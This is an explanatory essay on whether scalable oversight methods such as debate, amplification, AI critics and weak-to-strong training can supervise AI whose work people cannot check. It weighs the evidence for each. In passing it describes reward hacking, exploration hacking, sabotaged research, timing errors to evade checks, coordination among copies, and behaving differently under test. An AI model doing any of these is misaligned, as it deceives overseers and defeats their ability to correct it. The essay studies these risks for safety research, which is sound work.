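# Does Scalable Oversight Work? The Untested Assumption in Plans to Supervise Advanced AI

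## What is scalable oversight, and why do AI developers want it?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. The help usually comes from other AI systems. For example, one model writes a program, a second searches it for mistakes, and a person uses the second model's findings to judge the program. Developers want such methods because the standard way of shaping a language model's behaviour relies on human judgement, and a model trained that way tends to learn the mistakes in that judgement too.

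### Training from human feedback

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked it out on video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one they preferred. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those picks by giving each clip a score. The agent in training then practised against the score, its new behaviour supplied new clips, and the contractors compared those. For two outputs A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

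$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by one point, its predicted chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same loop on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked answers that the model had produced, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changed the language model so that its answers earned more reward. The reward model is used because people are slow, and once trained, it can score any number of answers that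 no person has read.

The formula includes only people's choices, with no term for whether A is actually better than B. Random errors do limited harm, and the 2017 system allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Errors that always go in the same direction are more harmful, because the reward model learns them just as well as it learns anything else.

Suppose a company asks a coding model to replace the software that decides which employees may see which customers' records, and the model returns a change of 50,000 lines. At ten lines a minute, a reviewer would need 83 hours, about two working weeks, just to read it, and longer to understand it. So she runs the tests, reads the summary and samples a few files. Suppose she then has two versions to compare. One has tidy comments and passes every test, but in a rare case it leaves a dismissed employee's access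 open. The other fixes that flaw but fails two outdated tests, and it includes a note disclosing the failures. She will probably prefer the first. The reward model learns that preference, and the next round of training makes the coding model more likely to write tidy comments and less likely to write candid notes. After enough rounds, the model becomes good at producing code that passes a brief inspection.

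This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to deceive. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model might learn to give answers that "look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed" if the checking is careless.

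The contractors of 2017 needed only three to five seconds per comparison because a backflip is easy to recognise. A large program is much harder to judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, described the general problem in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). As AI improves, it can take on harder tasks, while the difficulty of the tasks people can evaluate stays roughly the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where AI can take on tasks too hard for people to evaluate.

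### Two meanings of one term

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), where it names one of five research problems. In the paper's example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot want to maximise something like the user's satisfaction after a few hours spent inspecting the result in detail. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on those. The paper mainly suggests showing the robot its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and letting it learn which quick checks predict that reward, and when. No second AI system helps with the judging, and the user can tell whether the office is clean if given those few hours.

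Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They want methods that keep working where models have knowledge people lack, or where models deliberately mislead the people supervising them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes this definition next to the 2016 one as if they were variants, but they differ greatly. In the 2016 problem the right judgement exists but costs too much, whereas in the 2022 problem it may be unavailable at any price. Paying for two weeks of the reviewer's time would do much to solve the 2016 problem for her 50,000 lines, but it wouldn't help if the flaw depended on mathematics that nobody in the company could follow.

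The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes the high cost of frequent human evaluation from the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. The first problem is clearly already here, and it is easy to mistake for proof of the second. The programmer Ronacher (2026) points out in *The Final Bottleneck* that writing code used to be slower than reviewing it, and he describes one open-source project with more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Engineers at Salesforce report that oversized changes often got a superficial review even before AI, and that AI made this worse by producing more code per task across unrelated files. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly. These reports all concern reviewers who lack time, and they don't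 show how well those reviewers would do if they had enough.

### The main methods

Most of the proposals rely on the idea that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Leike points out that spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can choose a phone they could never build. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had earlier made this idea an explicit assumption, while acknowledging exceptions. For example, a bare yes or no gives the evaluator nothing to inspect, though also asking for an explanation usually fixes this.

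The claim that work is easier to check than to produce compares the two tasks for the same person. When a machine produces the work, the person's checking has to keep pace with the machine, and it may still be too hard for the person even if it is far easier than doing the task. A common response is to have machines do part of the checking as well.

In debate, two AI systems each answer a question, such as whether the 50,000-line change is safe to merge. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, to the human reviewer, who acts as judge. One claims that the change leaves access open to dismissed employees and quotes forty lines. The other replies that a function elsewhere closes the gap. A debater loses if it switches to a new line of argument, so the debate narrows to a point the reviewer can settle by reading a screenful of code. She then picks the winner. One side's gain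 is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors. Training on many such debates should produce a model that answers honestly even when no debate takes place. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and describes whether this is true in any particular setting as an empirical matter.

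Amplification trains a model using questions that are too hard for a person to answer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which the person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and she combines their answers into one. The model is then trained to give the combined answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work herself. Later its copies can handle harder pieces, so the team of person and copies stays somewhat ahead of the model alone, and the model keeps learning from the team's answers. If all goes well, the final model behaves like an enormous team of copies of the person. For the code change, the person might split "can anyone see records they shouldn't?" into "which functions read customer records?" and then, for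 each function, "does it check permissions first?". The method needs hard questions that can be split like this, which is difficult when a flaw exists only in the interaction of two distant files.

Recursive reward modelling applies RLHF to its own evaluation step. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge, such as summarising one file or comparing one function with its description. The assistant's reports then help the reviewer rate a second system, which writes whole code changes. That system can in turn help rate a third. Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels, with assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar for the human judge. They regard the scheme as a kind of amplification in which the person scores results, whereas Christiano and colleagues had the model copy an answer. Leike and colleagues warn that the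 new system may do anything with an aspect of the work that no assistant covers, and they leave open whether one assistant's mistakes cause larger ones in the system it helps to train.

AI-written critiques are the simplest form of help. A critic model receives a question and an answer and returns text that points out flaws in the answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), each comment is attached to the passage it concerns, so the reviewer can check that passage herself. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate critiques that people had written. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code, describe each bug and rank several critiques of the result, then used the rankings for RLHF. Because the planted bugs were known, it was possible to check whether the critic had found them. In real use the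 reviewer has no list of known bugs, so when the critic returns nothing, she cannot tell whether the code is sound or the critic is poor.

Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the overseer as weak as she is and puts its hope in the model under training. The inputs are a strong pretrained model and a set of labels from a weaker supervisor, some of them wrong. The strong model trains on those labels, and the hoped-for output is a model that performs better than the labels did. That could happen because a model able to write complicated code probably already has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to point at something the model knows. It could also go badly, since the model might learn to predict what the reviewer would say, errors included. Burns and colleagues study this with a small model in the place of the human supervisor, and they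 measure the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Here "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the method has recovered half the gap. This approach differs from scalable oversight in the narrow sense, which tries to improve the supervision itself, though both address the same problem.

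### Judgements that train and judgements that decide

The reviewer's verdict on the 50,000 lines can be used in two ways. It can help train a reward model, which changes how the coding model behaves in future, or it can decide whether this change goes into the company's software tonight. Most of the original proposals were designed for the first use. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that a finished system need only state its answer, without a debate. By contrast, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a protocol for overseeing an agent during deployment, as it acts in a sequence of steps. Deciding whether to release a whole model is also an example of the second use, with much higher stakes.

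Different mistakes matter for the two uses. A training signal that is wrong at random in one case out of ten can still teach a model a lot, because the errors don't push it in any consistent direction, but a gate that misses one dangerous change in ten lets that change through. A consistent blind spot is worse in a training signal than in a gate, because training pushes the model towards whatever the overseer fails to notice. A gate doesn't create this pressure unless developers repeatedly retrain a model until it passes.

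Some disagreement over whether anyone uses scalable oversight yet seems to come from confusing the two. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. But in a talk with the same title as her team's article, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) presents OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examines every proposed change to the company's internal code, as scalable oversight in practice. The reviewer checks outputs and mostly addresses the problem of volume. This is useful, but fairly different from training a system that knows more than its overseers do.

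### The oversight assumption

All of these methods rely on the oversight assumption, which is that a weaker overseer, with AI help, can judge a stronger system well enough to train it and to decide safely whether to deploy it. This assumption combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. *Constitutional AI* (2022), the paper in which Anthropic trained a model partly on another model's feedback, briefly identifies two of them. AI supervision may be able to handle powerful systems if the supervisor's capability keeps pace with theirs, and if the supervisor stays aligned with what people intended.

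The assumption is a prediction about future systems. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022 that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had to test their methods on tasks where somebody already knows the right answer and can mark the overseer's work. The hope, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), is that techniques that succeed where an expert can check the result will also succeed where no expert exists. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) writes that researchers want to know they are doing better on exactly those questions where they cannot say what doing better would mean.

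Leike and colleagues warned in their 2018 proposal that success was not guaranteed and that readers should not treat the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Developers have since built safety plans that depend on methods of this kind working.

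## What must be true for it to work, and what would count as evidence?

The oversight assumption consists of six claims, which can fail separately. For example, an AI critic might help the reviewer of those 50,000 lines find real flaws today, but stop helping once the coding model has trained for months on her verdicts. The table lists each claim with a result that would support it and one that would undermine it.

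| Claim | Supporting result | Undermining result |
|---|---|---|
| Checking work is easier than producing it. | Overseers tell good work from bad on tasks they could not do themselves. | Overseers misjudge the same problems that they cannot solve. |
| AI help informs the judge more than it misleads. | Judges are right more often with help than alone, even when some of the helpers argue for wrong answers. | Help makes judges more confident but no more accurate, or talks them out of correct views. |
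| Accuracy survives training against the judge. | After long training for the judge's approval, approved answers are as likely to be correct as before. | Approval keeps rising while independently measured correctness stalls or falls. |
| Accuracy survives a growing capability gap. | The same judges stay accurate as researchers pair them with stronger and stronger models. | Accuracy drops as the gap grows, and extra help does not restore it. |
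| The method extends to the tasks that matter for safety. | It works about as well on research plans and safety evidence as on exam questions. | Gains on exam questions disappear on tasks without agreed criteria. |
| The remaining error rate is tolerable for the use in question. | Even if every remaining error did its worst, the total harm would be acceptable. | One missed error could do irreversible harm, or the model can choose when its errors happen. |

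A developer who uses oversight both to train a model and to decide whether to release it needs all six claims to be true. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true would be 53%. The claims aren't independent, because very easy checking would make most of the others more likely, but the calculation shows why good evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the whole set. Some uses need fewer of the claims. A company that uses an AI critic only to decide which code changes to review more closely, and never trains on its verdicts, doesn't need the critic to stay accurate under training.

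### Is checking easier than producing?

Leike gives the fullest defence of this claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay from December 2022. Besides the examples of sports fans and phone buyers from his talk, he appeals to computer science. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. For example, anyone can check that a completed sudoku grid obeys the rules, but completing a huge one may take an enormous search. He also argues that managers spend far less time judging employees' work than the employees spend doing it, and that if those judgements were worthless, companies that skipped them should be outcompeting the others.

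Leike's one example with numbers is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. But at a conference that accepts one paper in four, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% is less impressive than it looks. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, because both can miss the same well-presented mistake. Leike concedes part of this when he limits his claim to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS and leaves open whether such papers advance science.

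He mainly cares about alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He argues that if this research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked. This shows how much depends on the claim, but it isn't evidence for it. The two situations also differ, because human researchers mostly try to be right and then to persuade, whereas a model trained on evaluators' approval produces whatever evaluators rate highly, sound or not.

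The essay lists exceptions, where checking something is harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a block of data contains one is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test them without a laboratory, so many products on the market lack the ingredients on the label. The exception closest to AI oversight involves training code. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input switches on. A reviewer who hasn't heard of this trick will miss the flaw when reading the malicious code.

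The appeal to P ≠ NP is incomplete because the conjecture doesn't establish how many real tasks are easy to check. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, so the conjecture implies only that some of these problems are hard to solve. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, yet no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A defender of the claim can reply that the reviewer can ask for a program that obviously stops and send back anything she cannot follow. This fails if a program seems to her to obviously do the right thing but in fact does something else. A capable model under pressure to please her is fairly likely to find programs like that.

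The everyday examples have a similar selection bias. People tend to watch, buy and outsource things they can judge. Reviewers also find their job easy partly because nobody expects them to catch every mistake. A reviewer who had to make sure there wasn't a single catastrophic flaw would have a much harder job.

A better version of the claim is that flaws are easier to confirm than to find. Searching a large program for a security hole is hard because the hole could be anywhere. Once somebody points to the line and describes the attack, the reviewer can try it. If AI assistants do the searching, she only has to confirm what they report, and Leike bases his hopes for AI-written code on this division of labour. This is much more plausible than expecting her to find everything herself. But it requires assistants that search well and report honestly, so it depends heavily on the claim that AI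 help informs more than it misleads. It is also hard to test, because people would rarely recognise a flaw that nobody can confirm. Software is a good place to look for such a flaw, because a working attack proves that a security hole is real. But Leike notes in his essay that running suspicious code may be dangerous. If the reviewer has to judge the code without running it, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding what somebody hid in it.

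Some correct answers may come without reasons a person could check. Leike discusses a model that predicts biological processes in detail but cannot explain its predictions. The model designs a drug that an equally capable assistant cannot explain either. If the drug has a side effect that takes decades to appear, human trials would not reveal it. Leike would reject work that a model cannot justify and accept a slower or worse solution. This avoids the danger as long as the overseer notices that the justification is missing.

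How hard it is to check work also depends on who produced it. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge solutions from all 15 without seeing the answer key. The verifiers usually recognised correct solutions, whoever wrote them, but became much worse at rejecting wrong ones as the producers got better. On mathematics, one large verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Harder problems don't fully explain the difference, because the comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently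 from there to a wrong answer.

The verifiers in the study often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the correct solutions they wrongly rejected coincided with a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Checking this way means producing a solution again, so it has none of the advantage that the claim promises. Using better problem-solvers as verifiers helped on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. These results count against the hope that checking stays easy while producers improve. They provide little evidence about how debate or newer verifiers would do, because the verifiers were unaided models from 2024 and 2025 and nobody had trained the producers against them.

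The term "generation-verification gap" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), it means that models verify better than they produce, much as a person may fail to remember a name but pick it out from a list. A big gap in this sense is good for overseers. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), it means that a model produces the right answer somewhere among many attempts but nobody manages to pick it out, which is bad for overseers. The paper's method narrows this gap by 14.5% on average by combining many unreliable verifiers.

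### Proofs a machine can check, and work it cannot

The clearest support for Leike's claim comes from mathematics in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reported that the result had passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes millions of lines of Lean, which would fill about 60,000 pages as a paper. Hardly anyone can read the proof, but two organisations, one of them the group behind Lean, confirmed it a day after its release.

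People can now know that a theorem is true from a proof they could not find and cannot follow. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. The program that checks it doesn't need to understand the idea behind the proof. If the program is sound, it rejects every invalid step, however clever the author is, so the capability gap doesn't matter. Leike's 2022 essay described a theorem-proving engine with a proof checker as a hypothetical example of a safe and useful system. Such systems now exist, and they can be cheap to run. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions to its problems cost roughly $2,000 in tokens in total, and the same model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

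Even here, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means and that the code contains no tricks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, looks at 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post still recommends some tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody has run them systematically. It also mentions a soundness bug in Lean itself, which is a kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a false proof.

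Translation is another weak point, because an AI system that turns a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A Lean proof still establishes a correctly stated theorem, but it doesn't show that the explanation people read is right. That matters for oversight because an overseer who approves a plan usually relies on the explanation. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He is relying on a program, though, and anyone can rerun it to reproduce the result.

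Most of the work that AI developers want to oversee has no such program. Nobody knows how to write "this model is safe to deploy" as a Lean theorem. Parts of a computer program can be formally specified, but writing down everything a company wants from its access-control software might take as long as writing the software. The tasks furthest from formal checking are what UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. AISI places much of alignment research in this group. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that his colleagues had focused their oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 but had not made much progress and didn't really know why.

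Whether checking is easier than producing therefore depends on the task. Checking is plainly easier for formal proofs, and probably easier for code when someone can demonstrate a reported flaw. For fuzzy tasks, the claim remains unproven. Unfortunately, people least need scalable oversight for the tasks where the claim is most secure, because they already have a checker for those.

### The debate safety case

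A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Its list of premises is probably the fullest for any oversight method. Existing techniques cannot yet support some of the steps, and the sketch marks where the evidence is missing.

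The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages that research, for example by inventing results. One copy of it answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, does whatever it likes with the machines for about 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper that would have taken people a week or two. Then the developers reset the datacentre. For this setting, a developer must defend four claims:

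1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the equilibrium claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategy, such as showing people a good counterargument, so that training can't reward it. The debaters' scores would then level off just as they would if the debaters had reached their best play. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model is not passing up much reward. They list several ideas, such as training a second model to predict how much reward further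 exploration would earn, but say that nobody knows how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

The error-rate claim can't be checked directly, because nobody can compare the answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imagined procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge rule at the end of every branch. This procedure would take far too much computation to run. A real debate follows only one branch, but two good debaters should steer towards the one that matters, much as a single game of Go gives some evidence of who the better player is. The developer then has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that the full procedure is nearly always right.

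Either part could fail. Human judges, or the models that imitate them in training, may repeat the same mistake, and extra training won't average it out. A word can also change its meaning between branches. Suppose one branch establishes that a program is "tested", meaning somebody ran it once, while another establishes that "tested" programs are safe, meaning programs that passed a full security review. A judge who sees only one branch finds nothing wrong, but the conclusion is false. The version of debate in the sketch doesn't prevent this. It also needs stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities fed into the procedure must not flip its outcome. Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank.

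Continued training supports the claim about deployment. After release, every answer and action still goes to debate, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the results, so it stays under the same pressure to be truthful. The finished paper gets a stricter test. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. How much the repetition helps depends on why checks fail. If each check misses one false paper in ten by chance, three checks miss only one in a thousand, but if the misses come from a blind spot that all the checks share, three checks still miss one in ten.

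The last claim restricts the argument to low-stakes uses, in which no small number of mistakes does much damage. Buhl and colleagues express the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, as a bound:

$$\text{loss} = O\left(\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho \varepsilon' T\right)$$

Here ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The √T term is the loss from catching mistakes late, and a hundred times as many decisions increase it only tenfold. The ε′ term is the loss from mistakes the judge never catches. It grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so in a long deployment most of the loss comes from the judge's errors, and faster retraining does not reduce it. If one action could release a dangerous system, ρ is enormous and the bound is useless however good the judge is.

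Because nobody can tell which errors remain, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much harm as possible, and argue that successful sabotage would take several. Suppose it takes five bad actions, each run has 1,000 actions, and the error rate is 0.1%. The average run then has one bad action, and runs with five would be rare if errors occurred at random. But a hundred runs would contain about a hundred bad actions in total, and a model that could choose when to err might put five of them in a single run. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team says the worst case for safety is a model that controls when its failures happen. The resets are meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with them, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

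They judge that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". It fails in high-stakes uses because a mistake can do its damage before retraining corrects it. They think the sketch could still be valuable if early systems did low-stakes alignment research under careful conditions. They assume a system that is only slightly superhuman, so the sketch largely leaves open the problem of a growing capability gap. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. Replacing debate with another method probably wouldn't shorten the list much, since Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, expects the same sub-problems to arise for other forms of oversight.

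*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases borrow the term from industries such as aviation but depart from their practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. AI developers, the paper argues, tend to justify a system after building it. The objection applies only partly to the debate sketch, which makes the deployment setting and continued training part of the argument from the start.

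### Testing an overseer who cannot know the answer

A good test of oversight needs a realistic task that is too hard for the overseer and a known answer, so that researchers can tell whether the overseer got it right. As Leike points out, these requirements conflict. When a real task is too hard for people to evaluate, it is hard to find someone who can supply the answer. Researchers have several ways around this problem, but each leaves something untested.

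Sandwiching puts a model between non-experts, who supervise it despite knowing less than it does, and experts, who then score the result. For example, volunteers without medical training might use a model to answer clinical questions, and doctors would mark the answers. This comes close to the real situation because the non-experts lack some of the model's ability as well as its knowledge. But the test needs experts who can judge the answers, so it can't cover tasks beyond human expertise. UK AISI's alignment team adds that oversight methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can oversee easily, which would hide the ways those methods fail on other tasks.

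Researchers can also create a gap by hiding information from the judge. For example, the debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only a question about it and the passages they quote. The researchers have the full text and know the answer. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues review, debate helped judges in such set-ups but did not clearly help when the information gap was small or absent. A quotation can immediately give a judge information she lacks, but it can't make her understand an argument that is too difficult for her. A good result with hidden information is therefore weak evidence about how debate would work with systems whose advantage is that they reason better than any person.

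Researchers can also use questions whose answers were published after the model's training data ended, such as which of two training methods did better in an experiment. The overseer decides whether to trust the model's prediction and its reasons, and the published result then shows whether the prediction was correct. This is a good way to test oversight of research judgement, because the question is real and the model cannot have memorised the answer. But a model might still score well by always picking the newer method, since journals and conferences prefer to publish successes. The test also only includes answers that human researchers could establish, so it shows nothing about results that no human team could confirm.

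The fourth approach is to plant errors, as in the bug-finding experiments with AI critics described earlier. Leike recommends doing this as a randomised trial. A person or a model takes a model's real answer to a real question and makes a second version with a subtle flaw. Each evaluator sees one version, chosen at random, and has to find the flaw if there is one. Some evaluators work alone and others have AI help, so the difference in their results measures how much the help improves evaluation. This method can be used more widely than sandwiching because no expert has to know the full correct answer.

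Planted errors have problems of their own. An assistant may detect that somebody has altered the text without understanding what is wrong with it. If the same model plants the flaws and then looks for them, it may recognise its own habits. Flaws planted by people may be too easy to find. The supposedly sound version can also contain mistakes. Most importantly for very capable systems, nobody can plant an error that no person or model has thought of, so the test leaves out the errors that people would most need an overseer to catch.

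UK AISI's team describes a larger version of the same idea. A red team, people whose job is to attack a system, trains bad goals into a model by methods of its choice. A second team, which doesn't know what was done, applies its alignment method, and the researchers measure how much bad behaviour is left. This tests whether a method can remove a real tendency as well as find a mistake in one answer. But the red team is human and has limited computing power, so the goals it trains in may differ from those a stronger system would develop by itself.

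When tasks exceed human expertise, oversight methods can only be tested indirectly. UK AISI's team suggests starting with a theoretical argument that a method keeps working on harder tasks, then testing the argument's assumptions instead of its conclusion. The stability assumption is a good candidate because researchers can test it without knowing which verdict in a debate is correct. They can change the debate's inputs slightly and see whether the verdict flips. Confidence about superhuman systems would then depend on the theory, which might leave out something important even if all its stated assumptions pass their tests.

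### What 3,000 trials without an error can show

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test cases with known answers, and the overseer judges all of them correctly. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

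$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

The developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about one in a thousand. That would be excellent for a training signal, but a gate that approves or blocks 100,000 actions a day could still make about 100 errors daily.

The bound covers only cases like those in the test. A test of three thousand exam questions doesn't bound the rate of errors about research plans, and a model that misbehaves only after a rare trigger will pass every trial that lacks the trigger. The bound also assumes that the people who score the test would notice every error. If they noticed only 17% of errors, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B caught the stronger model's wrong solutions, the same clean record would be compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%.

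Models that suspect a test weaken such evidence further, since they may behave differently when they think nobody is checking.

The bound tightens only in proportion to the number of error-free trials. If even one error in a million would be too many, the developer would need about three million such trials, each with an answer that somebody can verify.

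## Do debate and AI assistance help a weaker judge find the right answer?

Debate and AI assistance sometimes help a weaker judge find the right answer. They work best when the judge lacks a fact that someone can show her, and are much less dependable when she already has all the facts and needs to reason better about them. The evidence comes from experiments that measure a judge's accuracy without training any model on her verdicts.

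### People with an unreliable assistant

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help by letting people chat freely with a language model that was often wrong, then choose among four answers. Five people worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Another five worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories. They had five minutes per question, although reading the story would have taken 15 to 30 minutes. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

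On MMLU, people alone and the model alone both scored 57.2%, and the best prompting method raised the model's score to 65.6%. People using the model scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, people alone scored 48.6%, the model alone scored at most 66.9%, and people using the model scored 76.8%. On both tasks, people using the model did better than either did alone, but worse than experts, who score an estimated 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

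These figures leave out one of the five participants on each task. Those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, so the model could do little to improve their scores. The others saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer never does. They also became overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their confidence-weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

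*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, longer ones tended to end in wrong answers. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same team. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

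A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could explain. Suppose an unaided participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.43$$

If she keeps the answers she knows and copies the model on the rest, where it is right 57.2% of the time, her score is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

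That is almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured, and reaching it requires no skill at judging the model. The calculation is a bit generous because the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. People may also have had long conversations just because the questions were hard. Still, the MMLU result is weak evidence that people can tell when a model is wrong. If they were mostly deferring to the model, the benefit will shrink as models learn everything their users know.

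The QuALITY result holds up better. The same calculation predicts 72%, below the measured 76.8%, and conversation length was unrelated to accuracy. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and then search the story for it, so some of them were checking what the model told them.

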